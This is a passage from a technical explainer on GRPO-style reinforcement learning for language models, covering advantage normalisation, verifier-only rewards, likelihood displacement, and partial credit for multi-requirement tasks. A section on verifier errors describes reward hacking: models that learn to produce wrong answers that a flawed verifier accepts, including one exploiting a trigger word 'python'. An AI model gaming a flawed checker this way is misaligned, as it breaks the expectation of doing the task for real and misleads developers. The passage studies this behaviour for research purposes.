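The obvious remedy is not to divide, as in Dr. GRPO. RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each reward with the average of the other answers in the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the answers other than i. Bay and Yearick show that Dr. GRPO's advantages are exactly (G − 1)/G times these, so the two methods differ only by a constant that the learning rate can absorb. As Thrampoulidis and colleagues explain, RLOO estimates the gradient of the expected reward without bias, while dividing by the standard deviation introduces one. Both methods therefore bring the critical bonus back to 0.30. Groups without a correct answer still train on the heuristic alone, but in proportion to its weight.

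The division can change the mix of answers on which training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that, with a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted this mix by up to 0.19. Trained models with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can slow learning on hard prompts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this change shrinks the advantages nearly threefold when one answer in eight is correct. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter and a verifier-only reward. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

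Removing the division can also stop the model from learning a heuristic that the developer wants. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With GRPO, the model produced the right format 76 percent of the time. Without the division, that figure averaged zero over five runs, although tool-calling accuracy was about the same, at 29.3 percent without the division and 30.2 percent with it. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The arithmetic above suggests that the format reward may instead have been too small to have much effect without the division.

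### Normalising each reward separately

A different remedy is to standardise the verifier's output and the heuristic's score separately and then add them:

Aᵢ = (vᵢ − v̄)/s_v + w(hᵢ − h̄)/s_h

where s_v and s_h are the two standard deviations within the group and w is a weight. A reward that is the same for every answer in the group contributes zero.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when GRPO standardises the sum of several rewards, those with higher variance have more influence on the advantage. A verifier that rarely accepts an answer has low variance, so a small bonus can have more influence than the verifier. In the three-answer policy, the verifier's output has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.23 for a near-miss bonus of 0.5. MO-GRPO instead standardises each reward separately, then adds them with equal weights.

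Liu and colleagues apply the weight after standardising, as in the formula, so the weight can't cancel within a group. They then rescale all the advantages in the batch together, which doesn't change the balance between the two rewards. The next table compares the methods on the group of five near-misses and three other failures. The last column gives the critical value for the three-answer policy, averaged over groups of eight with one logit per answer.

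| Method | Near-miss advantage, bonus or weight 0.5 | Near-miss advantage, bonus or weight 0.005 | Value above which the correct answer loses probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | +0.77 | +0.77 | almost zero |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.19 | +0.002 | 0.30 |
| RLOO | +0.21 | +0.002 | 0.30 |
| Separate normalisation, weighted afterwards | +0.39 | +0.004 | 0.40 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | +0.77 | +0.77 | none; it loses at any bonus |

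Equal weights are risky here because they make the bonus's original size irrelevant in every group, including those with a correct answer. In the group with one correct answer, five near-misses and two other failures, equal weights give the correct answer an advantage of +1.35 and each near-miss +0.40. Plain GRPO with a bonus of 0.5 favors the correct answer more.

Equal weights did work well for Ichihara and colleagues on translation, where neither reward was a rare pass/fail signal. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model simplified the English instead of translating it into Japanese. A separate language model judged GRPO's translations better than the original model's 35.6 percent of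 the time, compared with 42.6 percent for Dr. GRPO and 68.8 percent for separate normalisation.

*Two is better than one* (2026) compares normalising rewards separately before adding them with standardising their sum, using the same prompts and random seeds on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then declined when the sum was standardised. The rewards came from the model's own outputs, without a verifier.

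The closest test for a shaped reward is an experiment by Liu and colleagues on mathematics. They paid 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, correct or not. On their smallest model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Separate normalisation recovered better, but all three models still ended below their starting accuracy on AIME problems:

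| Model | Before training | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

The answers did become much shorter, and accuracy on another benchmark, Minerva, rose for all three models under both methods. Accuracy on AIME may have fallen partly because some hard problems need more than 4,000 tokens.

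Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 points under separate normalisation. Cancellation can't explain the small change under separate normalisation, because that method applies the weights after standardising. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns the easier reward first unless its weight is very small. They saw a clear change on AIME only at a weight of 0.25.

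Verma had less success with separate normalisation. Of four runs, one with five separately normalised rewards failed, another was unstable, and the other two learned nothing. None beat a baseline with a correctness gate. The runs are weak evidence against the method because they are reported only as annotated logs, one ended when it ran out of memory, and they differed in more than their normalisation. Verma concluded that the first failure occurred because giving every reward a comparable scale diluted the signal from correctness, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

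## What a verifier-only reward guarantees, and where it falls short

Separate normalisation and the other remedies above limit a heuristic's influence relative to the verifier's, while dropping the heuristic removes that influence. If the verifier is accurate and training follows the exact gradient on a single prompt, a verifier-only reward can't reduce the total probability of correct answers.

### Why the correct mass can't fall

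With no heuristic (λ = 0), the earlier equation for the change in the correct mass p reduces to

dp/dt = ‖∇p‖² ≥ 0

The expected reward is p itself, so small steps along its exact gradient can only raise p or leave it unchanged.

The proof works for any model whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, including a neural network.

If each answer has its own logit, we can calculate the rate. The derivative of p with respect to the logit of y is π(y)(v(y) − p), which is (1 − p)π(y) for a correct answer and −pπ(y) for a wrong one. Squaring these derivatives and adding them up gives

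dp/dt = (1 − p)² S_C + p² S_W

where S_C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct answers and S_W is the same sum for the wrong ones. The first term comes from raising the logits of correct answers and the second from lowering those of wrong answers.

In the three-answer policy, S_C is 0.0004 and S_W is 0.5524, so p rises at 0.000605 per unit of time, or about 3 percent of its current value. More than a third of this increase comes from the second term, because the near-miss is common enough for its logit to fall noticeably.

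The guarantee gives the direction of training but no minimum speed. In the formula, S_C is at most p² and S_W is at most (1 − p)², so p can't grow faster than 2p²(1 − p)². Doubling a correct mass of 0.02 therefore takes at least 12.5 units of time, and doubling one of 0.001 takes at least 250.

### A common correct answer can displace a rare one

The proof covers the total probability of the correct answers but not the probability of each one. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, and the other 0.68 is spread over many wrong answers, each with a negligible probability. The total probability of the correct answers is 0.32.

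| Answer | π | A | πA | Change in log π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common correct answer | 0.30 | +0.68 | +0.2040 | +0.143 |
| Rare correct answer | 0.02 | +0.68 | +0.0136 | −0.048 |
| Each wrong answer | near 0 | −0.32 | near 0 | −0.061 |

The total probability of correct answers rises at 0.042 per unit of time, but the rare correct answer loses probability almost as fast as the wrong ones do. Although it has the same advantage as the common correct answer, its logit rises one-fifteenth as fast. A near-miss displaced a correct answer through the same arithmetic, but no heuristic is involved here.

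With separate logits, a correct answer y loses probability exactly when

π(y) < S_C − S_W · p/(1 − p)

Common wrong answers help keep the rare correct answer from losing probability, because they free up more probability as they become less likely. If three equally likely wrong answers shared the 0.68, the rare correct answer would still gain slightly, but with four it would lose probability.

The rare answer doesn't recover later in training. Under the same equations, it has fallen to about 0.3 percent by the time the common answer reaches 90 percent, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. A policy that always gives the common answer already earns the highest possible reward, so the reward does nothing to restore the rare one.

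A KL penalty changes the policy that training should reach. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy that maximises the expected advantage minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(A/β), where A is the answer's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to one. All correct answers have the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. In the example, when correct answers hold 90 percent of the probability in total, the rare one would hold 5.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. However, a run with a small β may stay far from this optimum for a long time.

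Sampling can also cause a model to lose rare answers. Fan and colleagues derive the optimum for a single finite batch, where the probability of every answer missing from the batch is multiplied by the same factor. Whenever every correct answer in the batch was more probable than every wrong one, this factor is below one, and all the missing answers lose probability, whether right or wrong. This tends to happen on prompts that the model already answers well.

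Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group leaves out a rare set of correct answers but still produces an update. If that set has total probability τ, the probability for a group of N samples is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (p − τ)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

For the rare answer in the example, this is 41 percent with two samples, 80 percent with eight, 52 percent with 32 and 8 percent with 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. Developers commonly use sizes in between.

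A simulation to test the idea used 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes, however, the correct answers that became less likely had together held most of the initial total.

They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO at five group sizes. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single answer, and pass@256 is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 answers is correct. The last column shows how much training lowered the model's probability of producing a fixed set of correct solutions that had been rare before training.

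| Samples per group | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

With eight samples, training more than tripled pass@1 but left pass@256 more than six points below the untrained model. The rare correct solutions also lost the most likelihood at that sample size. This fits the theory reasonably well, but a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that common correct answers displaced rare ones. Plyusov and colleagues found that pass@k also fell on mazes with only one correct path each, where the model must have stopped solving some mazes rather than lost alternative solutions to them.

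F-GRPO gives less weight to groups with more correct answers by multiplying each group's advantages by (1 − the fraction of correct answers)^γ. With γ = 0.5, a group with seven correct answers out of eight keeps 35 percent of its weight, and a group with one keeps 94 percent. With eight samples per group, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. Across nine combinations of model and training method, pass@256 on mathematics rose by an average of 3.9 points.

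### Training on wrong answers only

Another way to protect rare correct answers is to stop rewarding the common ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split the verifier's reward into two objectives and trained models on each separately. One objective raises the probability of correct answers, and the other lowers the probability of wrong ones.

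With exact gradients, rewarding correct answers and penalizing incorrect ones would be equivalent. The probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer add up to one, so raising the first has the same gradient as lowering the second. Any difference between the trained models must come from sampling, finite steps or details of the implementation.

Updates from single samples behave differently. When the model samples a correct answer and the update raises its probability, softmax lowers the probability of every other answer, including other correct ones. When the model samples a wrong answer and the update lowers its probability, the other answers gain in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues derive this for individual tokens and argue that training against wrong answers therefore preserves the model's other plausible solutions.

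The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on correct answers raised pass@1, but pass@k fell below the untrained model's once k exceeded 8. Training only on wrong answers gave a pass@1 comparable to GRPO's and kept pass@256 at or above the untrained model's level. It also kept the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, close to its original value.

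The contrast was larger on Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Negative training reached a pass@1 of 94.0 percent on the MATH benchmark and GRPO reached 93.9 percent, both close to the 94.5 percent the model scores with reasoning switched on. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. In the conference version, they added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and drew the same overall conclusion.

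These models already assigned substantial probability to correct solutions. Negative training redistributes probability according to the model's existing probabilities, so the results may not carry over to prompts where correct answers are extremely rare.

### Wrong answers that resemble correct ones

If each answer has its own logit, sampling by itself doesn't reduce the total probability of correct answers. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so a small update raises the logits of the sampled correct answers, lowers those of the sampled wrong ones and leaves all others unchanged. The update therefore raises the total probability of correct answers or leaves it the same.

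Shared parameters remove this protection, because lowering a wrong answer's probability can also lower that of a correct answer that resembles it. GRPO's update on one prompt still points along ∇p when averaged over all possible groups. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change that direction, because a verifier-only reward has only two values. But the update from a single group can point in a different direction.

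Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied this problem and named it Lazy Likelihood Displacement. It occurs for a correct answer y when training leaves

log π_after(y) < log π_before(y) + ε

for a small constant ε ≥ 0. The definition includes answers that gain almost nothing as well as those that lose probability, so it is broader than displacement. It also concerns one particular correct answer. The correct mass may rise at the same time.

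A short calculation shows how it happens. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y). After a small GRPO update on a group with both correct and wrong answers, the log-probability of a correct answer y changes in proportion to

(average of ⟨g(y), g(y′)⟩ over the correct answers) − (average of ⟨g(y), g(y′)⟩ over the wrong answers)

Suppose the group has one correct answer, whose gradient has length 1. If the wrong answers' gradients have an average inner product of 0 with that gradient, the correct answer gets the full gain. If the average is 0.9, it gets a tenth of that gain, and if the average is above 1, it loses probability. The average can exceed 1 if the wrong answers have longer gradients, as improbable answers often do.

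Deng and colleagues prove a more detailed version in terms of the model's internal representations of tokens. Their proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent each context independently. Tokens in wrong answers do the most harm to the correct answer's probability when the model represents their contexts much like those in the correct answer and makes similar prediction errors in both.

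One experiment measured how a single GRPO update changes the log-likelihood of correct answers. It sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the groups with both correct and wrong answers. For every question, it reset the model, made one update and recorded the average change across the correct answers. Their log-likelihood fell for a significant share of questions on DeepSeek-1.5B, and rose only slightly for many questions on Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-Math-1.5B.

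They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero. The gains grew several times larger on many of the questions that had shown little or no gain, so the penalties on wrong answers had been suppressing the correct ones. The penalties had been helping on some questions, where the gains shrank without them.

The wrong answers on the worst-affected questions were often nearly right. Some gave the right result in the wrong format. In another example from the paper, the question is how many numbers below 30 are both odd and prime. One wrong answer defines both sets sensibly but drops 29 from their intersection, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct steps in that answer as much as the mistake.

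The theory also had some success at predicting which questions would suffer. Deng and colleagues ranked questions by a score based on their theorem. For Qwen-Math-1.5B, six of the top ten were among the ten questions with the smallest likelihood change. A random ranking would match about two.

Their remedy estimates how much each token in a wrong answer harms the sampled correct answers, and shrinks the penalty on tokens above a threshold. They call the method NTHR, for negative token hidden reward. In the single-update test, it improved the likelihood change consistently. They then trained full models and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

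| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The gains are consistent but small, and some benchmarks have very few problems. On the 3B model, accuracy on AMC problems rose from 35.0 to 47.5 percent, which is five more problems out of 40. Those five problems account for the entire average gain. These scores are weaker evidence for the remedy than the likelihood measurements are for the effect.

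Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 1.3 points lower when trained without any penalties (negative advantages) than with ordinary GRPO. This is consistent with what Zhu and colleagues found about the value of wrong answers.

Lazy Likelihood Displacement is also a reason to use partial credit, since a bonus for near-misses reduces the penalty on the steps they share with correct answers. NTHR is designed to reduce the same penalty without rewarding the error itself.

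### Search agents

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a more severe fall in the likelihood of correct responses in models that call a search engine before answering. In one run, the likelihood barely changed at first, then declined steadily from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose during both periods. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

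During the middle phase, the model was getting more answers right, so the total probability of correct responses wasn't falling, even though each sampled correct response was becoming less likely. The model may have been spreading its probability over more versions of the correct responses, which would fit the slow rise in the entropy of its output.

Deng and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that wrong responses increasingly began with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60 percent of them retrieved the same documents as a correct response did, so penalising them also penalised that search. The second is that the model assigns lower probability to what it writes after search results, which are text it didn't write. Improbable wrong responses affect the update more, which lowers the likelihoods further. In single-update tests between steps 120 and 140, correct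 responses became less likely on more than half of the questions.

LLDS is an extra penalty that applies when an update makes a search or an answer less likely overall. It covers responses with a zero or positive advantage and acts only on the tokens that lost likelihood. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models tested, while the runs with LLDS remained stable. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 48.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 31.2 to 36.0 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. A variant that applies less of the penalty to the final answer reached 44.0 percent on Qwen2.5-3B.

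The GRPO scores come from an earlier project's best checkpoints before collapse, so they don't exaggerate the harm from the collapse. The experiment is less conclusive about the cause, because LLDS resists any loss of likelihood in these responses, including losses unrelated to similar wrong answers, and this broader effect might be what stabilises training.

### When the verifier accepts a wrong answer

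The proof of monotonicity applies to the answers that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are correct. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the full reward of 1 and affects the gradient as a correct answer would.

In the example with two correct answers, suppose instead that the answer with probability 0.30 is wrong but passes the check, and only the one with probability 0.02 is right. All the numbers stay the same. The total probability of accepted answers rises, the correct answer's probability initially shrinks by about 4.8 percent of its value per unit of time, and training ends with a policy that almost always gives the wrong answer. Under the earlier definition this is reward hacking, because the two answers earn the same reward. But the correct answer loses probability because it started out rarer, just as it did in the original example.

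*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the general conditions. Let a be the total probability of accepted answers and q the share of them that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the correct mass is a(1 − q), and it falls when

a · dq/dt > (1 − q) · da/dt

The left side is the loss from accepted answers becoming worse on average, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted. The share q itself grows exactly when

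⟨s_H − s_G, s_G − s_N⟩ + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

s_G, s_H and s_N are the gradients of the log-probabilities of three groups: correct answers, wrong answers that pass, and rejected answers. The second term can't be negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so passing errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can offset this if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour them over wrong answers that pass.

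In the same paper's simulations, the trend in correctness depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout. When 30 percent were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10 percent were wrong, it kept rising until the simulation ended.

The language-model experiment used the digit-replacement task described earlier, with a verifier that checks only the last two digits. Qwen2-0.5B first went through supervised training on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and 40 percent answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

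*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training data can't show whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both cases. A method that uses only this data therefore can't guarantee to reduce the errors without also reducing correct answers. The proof assumes that developers know nothing about correctness beyond the verifier's output, so reading even a few answers would give them information that the proof excludes.

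The paper's remedy uses such checks, or audits, to find accepted answers that are wrong, and adds a push against them. It removes the part of this push that would change how fast the total acceptance grows. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2 percent of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when only a quarter of accepted answers were audited.

Not every verifier error is this harmful. If the verifier wrongly accepts a random fraction f₊ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a random fraction f₋ of correct ones, the expected reward is

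f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) p

If a verifier makes random errors at fixed rates, the gradient of the expected reward is a constant times ∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. As long as the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than one, the constant is positive, so p still can't fall, though learning is slower. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one experiment that flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9 percent without the flips. Some models tolerate less noise than the formula allows, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped.

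Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more harm. In another experiment in the survey, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics accept very few wrong answers but reject between 7 and 14 percent of correct ones on average, often because of notation. A rejected correct answer gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one, so training can shift probability away from it and towards correct answers written in the expected way. Unit tests for code more often accept wrong programs.

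### When no sampled answer is correct

A verifier-only reward also fails when correct answers are too rare. As with the silent groups described earlier, GRPO makes no update if every answer in a group is wrong. With a correct mass of 0.001, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers contains a correct one. The exact gradient isn't zero, but it is so small that training may produce no success within a realistic budget.

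The objective that Zhu and colleagues used for negative training doesn't have this gap, because it lowers the probability of every sampled wrong answer without comparing it with the group. That probability moves mostly to other answers that were already likely, which on a hard prompt may also be wrong.

### The scope of the guarantee

Training normally uses many prompts at once. With exact gradients, it raises the average probability of a correct answer across those prompts, but the probability for a single prompt can fall if its gradient opposes the combined gradient of the others. Fan and colleagues show a related effect in a small experiment with cat breeds as answers. Training only on one breed lowered accuracy on another that the model represented similarly, and accuracy fell faster when the two breeds were more closely related. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's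 rewards, which weights prompts unequally, so even the average isn't guaranteed to rise.

| Training with a verifier-only reward and small steps | What can't fall | What can still fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt, exact gradient | Total probability of accepted answers | Any particular accepted answer |
| One prompt, GRPO groups, one logit per answer | Total probability of accepted answers | Any particular accepted answer |
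| One prompt, GRPO groups, shared parameters | Nothing in a single update, although the average update raises the total | The total, after an unfavourable group |
| Several prompts, exact gradient of the average reward | Average acceptance over the prompts | Acceptance on an individual prompt |

"Accepted" can be read as "correct" in every row only if the verifier makes no errors, or makes them at random and not too often.

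## Partial credit in tasks with several requirements

With a verifier-only reward, an answer that meets nine out of ten requirements scores the same as one that meets none. Partial credit distinguishes the two, but it rewards answers that the verifier rejects, so the guarantee about the probability mass on correct answers no longer applies. Experiments with instructions, counterexamples, checklists and numerical answers have given mixed results, and there is little direct evidence for program code.

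### Two constraints in one instruction

Shang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They added the same two constraints to each of 4,000 general requests, taking the constraints from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They built several such datasets, each with its own pair of constraints, and used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that a response met. The other, a verifier-only reward, gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

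Each training step sampled 96 responses to each of 16 prompts. The share of these 1,536 responses that met both constraints directly estimates the correct mass, averaged over the prompts in the batch.

When the model started out much better at meeting one constraint than the other, partial credit could train it to meet only the easier one, while the verifier-only reward could teach it to meet both. When the model met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

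The verifier-only reward was unreliable, though. In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. Fixing the random seed didn't remove the variation, because GPU computations differ slightly from run to run. Each run sampled about 1.5 million responses. If one in 100,000 met both constraints and that rate never improved, the run would contain only about 15 successes, so a lucky early batch could decide the outcome. Results were more consistent when the model met both constraints reasonably often from the start.

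For other constraint pairs in the appendix, however, Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints quickly under partial credit, even though one had started out far more common than the other. The verifier-only reward did as well on some of these pairs and failed on others, often where almost no initial response met both constraints. A large gap between the starting probabilities is therefore not enough to predict that partial credit will fail.

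These experiments also do not show how often either outcome occurs, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported the ones they considered representative. They describe the failures under partial credit as stalling, meaning that the total probability of correct answers failed to rise, which is a weaker finding than a sustained fall.

The large groups probably helped the verifier-only reward. When correct answers have a total probability of 1 percent, about 62 percent of groups of 96 contain a success, compared with 8 percent of groups of eight. A developer who could sample only smaller groups would see more runs in which the model learns nothing.

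A developer can also switch rewards during training. Shang and colleagues cite *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that almost never gave a fully correct answer at the start. Giving partial credit first and then rewarding only fully correct answers worked better than rewarding only fully correct answers throughout.

### Why the harder constraint can stay unlearned

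It matters how difficulty is split between the constraints. Suppose the model meets both constraints 1.4 percent of the time. It could meet the easy one with probability 0.70 and the hard one with probability 0.02, or each with probability about 0.118. The constraints are independent at the start in both cases. The table gives the initial rate of change of the log-probability of meeting both, computed with exact gradients.

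| Starting probabilities | What has its own logit | 0.5 per constraint | 1 for both, otherwise 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 and 0.02 | Each combination of constraints met | −0.026 | +0.021 |
| 0.118 and 0.118 | Each combination of constraints met | +0.075 | +0.022 |
| 0.70 and 0.02 | Each constraint | +0.041 | +0.015 |
| 0.118 and 0.118 | Each constraint | +0.092 | +0.022 |

In the top two rows, the model treats "both", "easy only", "hard only" and "neither" as four separate answers. If the starting probabilities of meeting the two requirements are unequal, "easy only" has a probability of 0.686 and acts like the near-miss in the three-answer policy, so partial credit lowers the probability of "both". If they are equal, most of the probability is on "neither", no single near-miss dominates, and partial credit works more than three times as fast as the verifier-only reward. Results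 under the verifier-only reward are almost the same in both cases.

In the bottom two rows, the model can adjust each constraint separately. Partial credit then raises the correct mass even when the split is unequal, though about three quarters of the initial gain comes from the easy constraint. The hard constraint's log-probability rises at a rate of 0.010, compared with 0.013 under the verifier-only reward. This is one possible explanation for the appendix cases in which the model learned both constraints under partial credit despite an unequal start.

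Once the model always meets the easy constraint, every response earns either 0.5 or 1 under partial credit, and either 0 or 1 under the verifier-only reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same advantages in both cases, so from then on the two rewards train the model in the same way. Any difference between their results comes from earlier training. If learning the easy constraint has cut the share of responses that meet the hard one to one in 1,000, only about 9 percent of groups of 96 contain such a response, and progress becomes very slow.

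### Counterexamples to false theorems

Partial credit can also change which wrong answers a model gives without changing how often it is right. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false statements in undergraduate mathematics. They removed one hypothesis from each of a set of true theorems and kept the cases where the result was false and a language model could write a working checker for it. The collection, SymCE, has 4,707 statements.

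A counterexample must satisfy all the remaining hypotheses and make the conclusion fail. The checker tests each condition separately, so partial credit is easy to compute. The model can also answer NONE to claim that no counterexample exists. Every statement in the training data is false, so NONE is always wrong during training.

Zouak and colleagues first trained the model on 1,000 examples of counterexamples, then applied GRPO with four samples per prompt and one of two rewards:

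| Component | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining hypotheses | 0.25 × the share satisfied | – |
| Conclusion fails | +0.65 | +1 |
| Correct format | +0.10 | – |
| Answering NONE | −0.30 | – |
| Answer the checker can't read | −1 | −1 |

The sparse reward ignores the hypotheses, so it is not a verifier-only reward. An object that violates a hypothesis still receives the full 1 if the conclusion fails. In the run that Zouak and colleagues describe in detail, the sparsely trained model made the conclusion fail in 59 percent of its answers to test statements but gave a valid counterexample in only 50 percent. About 9 percent of its answers were thus near-misses that received the same reward as a correct answer. The dense reward, by contrast, ranks a valid counterexample above everything else. Comparing the two rewards therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding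 only fully correct answers.

Both rewards produced similar success on the 201 held-out false statements. The other two rows are for 347 true theorems, which the model should recognise as true. Success rates are measured with the model choosing its most likely token at each step, except for pass@8, which uses random samples. The trained models' figures are averages over four seeds.

| Measure | Before any training | After training on examples | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
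| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid counterexample | 0.30 | 0.35 (one seed) | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Valid counterexample, pass@8 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| True theorem recognised, training-style prompt | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| True theorem recognised, direct true-or-false question | 0.36 | 0.21 (one seed) | 0.71 | 0.75 |

On false statements, dense training changed which wrong answers the model gave without making correct answers less likely. If anything, the densely trained model found slightly more valid counterexamples. When it failed, it tended to offer an object that satisfied both the hypotheses and the conclusion. The sparsely trained model gave the wrong answer NONE more often, in 10 percent of cases against 2 percent. NONE is the correct answer for true theorems, which explains the large gap between the models there.

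The gap depends on the prompt. It appeared in all four seeds with the training-style prompt, but shrank to four points with a direct true-or-false question, and in one seed the dense reward did better. Zouak and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the training-style prompt. They also compared the two rewards on a second model, Gemma-3-4B, but with only one seed. The model trained with the dense reward again found more counterexamples (39 percent against 34) and recognised fewer true theorems on the direct question (53 percent against 59).

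They attribute the gap to partial credit for the hypotheses, but the dense reward also penalises NONE, which could produce much of the same behaviour. A well-formatted NONE scores −0.20, while a wrong object that satisfies every hypothesis scores 0.35. Without partial credit for the hypotheses, that object would still score 0.10 for its format, which is higher than the score for NONE.

GRPO makes the distinction harder to see. In a group with one wrong object and three NONE answers, the wrong object gets an advantage of +1.73 with or without credit for the hypotheses, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the reward difference. Under the sparse reward, all four answers earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A run that kept the partial credit but dropped the penalty on NONE would distinguish between the two explanations.

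An unreliable checker is a less likely explanation, because one of the researchers independently judged 177 of the checker's decisions and agreed with 173.

### Checklists and noisy judges

Partial credit has its strongest results in tasks without an exact verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, most with five to eight items. A separate language model answered each question about a response, and the reward was the fraction of "yes" answers. They trained Cohere's Command R7B this way with GRPO on about 56,000 prompts.

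On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the score rose from 73.9 to 84.2 percent with a judge of 20 billion parameters and to 85.0 percent with one of 120 billion. A run rewarded by rule-based checks like IFEval's own reached 88.9 percent. Checklist credit produced most of that run's improvement without using those rules in training.

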